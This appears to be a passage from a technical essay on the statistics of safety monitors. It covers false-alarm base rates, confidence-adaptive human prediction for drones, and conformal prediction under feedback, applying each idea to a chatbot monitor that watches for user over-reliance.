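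Even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations while flagging 5% of safe ones, only about one alarm in 63 is real. Any automatic response to an alarm therefore has to do little damage to users whose conversations are safe.

Some monitors combine several uncertain signals. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives an example in which a detector assigns two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of referring to a confidential company. A monitor that ignores probabilities below 0.5 treats both messages as harmless. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one message refers to the company is 59%. Without assuming independence, it could be as high as 70%. The paper's method calculates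 such upper limits for long sequences of actions. Independence would be a risky assumption in a conversation too, because a detector that misreads one message will probably misread similar messages from the same user.

### When a person departs from the model

All these calculations can be wrong if the user doesn't fit the model. Robotics researchers have developed ways to detect this as it happens. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. The drone predicts that the person will head for a known destination and gives each possible step a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q measures how well the step serves that goal and β measures how closely the person follows the model. A high β puts nearly all the probability on the direct route,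 while a β of zero makes every step equally likely.

The drone updates its belief about β after every step. Suppose the person can go straight ahead or turn to either side, and that a turn scores one unit worse. The probability of a turn to a particular side is about 0.00005 if β is 10 and 0.33 if β is 0.05, so observing one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by about 7,200. The drone's predictions then spread out, and it avoids a larger area. It also gives older steps less weight, since otherwise a long walk in a straight line could outweigh a recent change of course.

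The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone's flight around them. When people detoured around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone generally kept further away from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

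A chatbot could test its user model in a similar way. Suppose it gives weight w to the three-state table and weight 1 − w to a crude alternative in which every next state is equally likely. For a user known to be in reliance, the next-turn risks are:

| Weight on the table, w | Risk if the AI agrees | Risk if the AI redirects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 19% |
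| 0 | 33% | 33% |

As confidence in the table falls, the estimated risks rise and move closer together. When w is zero, the monitor can still raise an alarm but can't rank the two replies. A drone can move away from the person when confidence in its predictions is low, but a chatbot has no equally reliable response, because changing the subject, redirecting and ending the conversation all affect the user.

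*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) suggests that when a robot infers a person's intentions poorly, it should switch to a more conservative filter that does not depend on that inference. To do the same with a chatbot, someone would first have to establish which replies are conservative for users who don't fit the user model.

Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person doesn't react to the drone. They replayed recorded walks, so nobody could step aside or stop to look. This assumption doesn't hold for a chatbot, because its replies are meant to affect the user.

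### When a filter changes its own data

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee without assuming a particular form for people's behaviour. For example, a researcher compares the predicted and actual walking paths of 99 pedestrians and records the largest error for each. The 90th smallest of these errors becomes a safety radius. The next pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of staying within this radius of the predicted path.

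This guarantee, like Schirmer and colleagues' alarm, requires the old and new data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. An AI that acts on the prediction can break this condition. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025). A smaller radius lets a car pass closer to pedestrians, who may then move differently, which can make the radius invalid. New measurements lead to a new radius, which changes the car's route again.

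The same thing could happen to the monitor in the three-state example. Suppose users notice that the chatbot redirects them whenever they ask it to make a personal decision, and those in reliance learn to avoid such requests. The cue then appears in 30% of their messages instead of 70%. When a message lacks the cue, the monitor still calculates an 8.6% chance of reliance, but the correct figure is now 18%. The actual risk of agreeing is 3.6%, about twice the monitor's estimate. The filter has changed what users write without making them safer, and this has made its monitor less accurate.

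Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues respond by changing the AI's policy in stages. After each stage they measure people's behaviour under the current policy, then add a margin for how much it might change under the next one. Let r be the current radius, q the radius that the latest measurements support, and κ a limit on how much people's movements can change for each unit of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the next radius is:

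(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation with several drones, the radius r started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore 3.82 metres rather than 1.31, and after a few more stages the radius fell to about 1 metre.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the target was for 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the predicted region. The method met this target throughout when it included the margin. When the team remeasured without the margin, the share of paths inside the region fell almost to zero in the early stages and recovered only once the radius settled. When they measured only once, the share stayed near zero.

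The method needs a safe policy to start from and a correct value for κ. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not cover the drone simulation, where the radius settled anyway. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) applies repeated calibration to decisions that affect the outcomes they predict, and tests it on predictions of credit default.

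*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar margin to controllers that use barrier functions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the old data instead. Such methods generally give more weight to past conversations that the new policy would make more likely. Reweighting can correct for an AI that gives familiar replies more or less often than before, but it can't supply evidence about replies the AI has never given, or about users who have started to respond differently to the same reply. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee when an AI updates its policy repeatedly and each version determines the data for the next.

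A monitor can also adjust its threshold during use. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) does this to decide when a learned safety policy should take over from the ordinary one. The guarantee behind this method limits only the average rate of prediction errors over time. A monitor with a 5% limit could stay within it over 1,000 turns and still be wrong on all 50 turns in which a user is in crisis.

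κ would be the hardest number to obtain for a chatbot. Limits on walking speed and reaction time help bound how much a pedestrian can change course, but there are no comparable limits on how much a person might change when a chatbot becomes warmer or redirects them more often. Randomised trials can estimate the average change, such as the 2.7-point rise in reliance in the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, but the margin has to cover nearly every user, including those who react far more strongly than average. Each recalibration would also need new conversations with known outcomes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues could simulate 1,000 pedestrians at every stage, whereas dependence on a chatbot may take months to appear.
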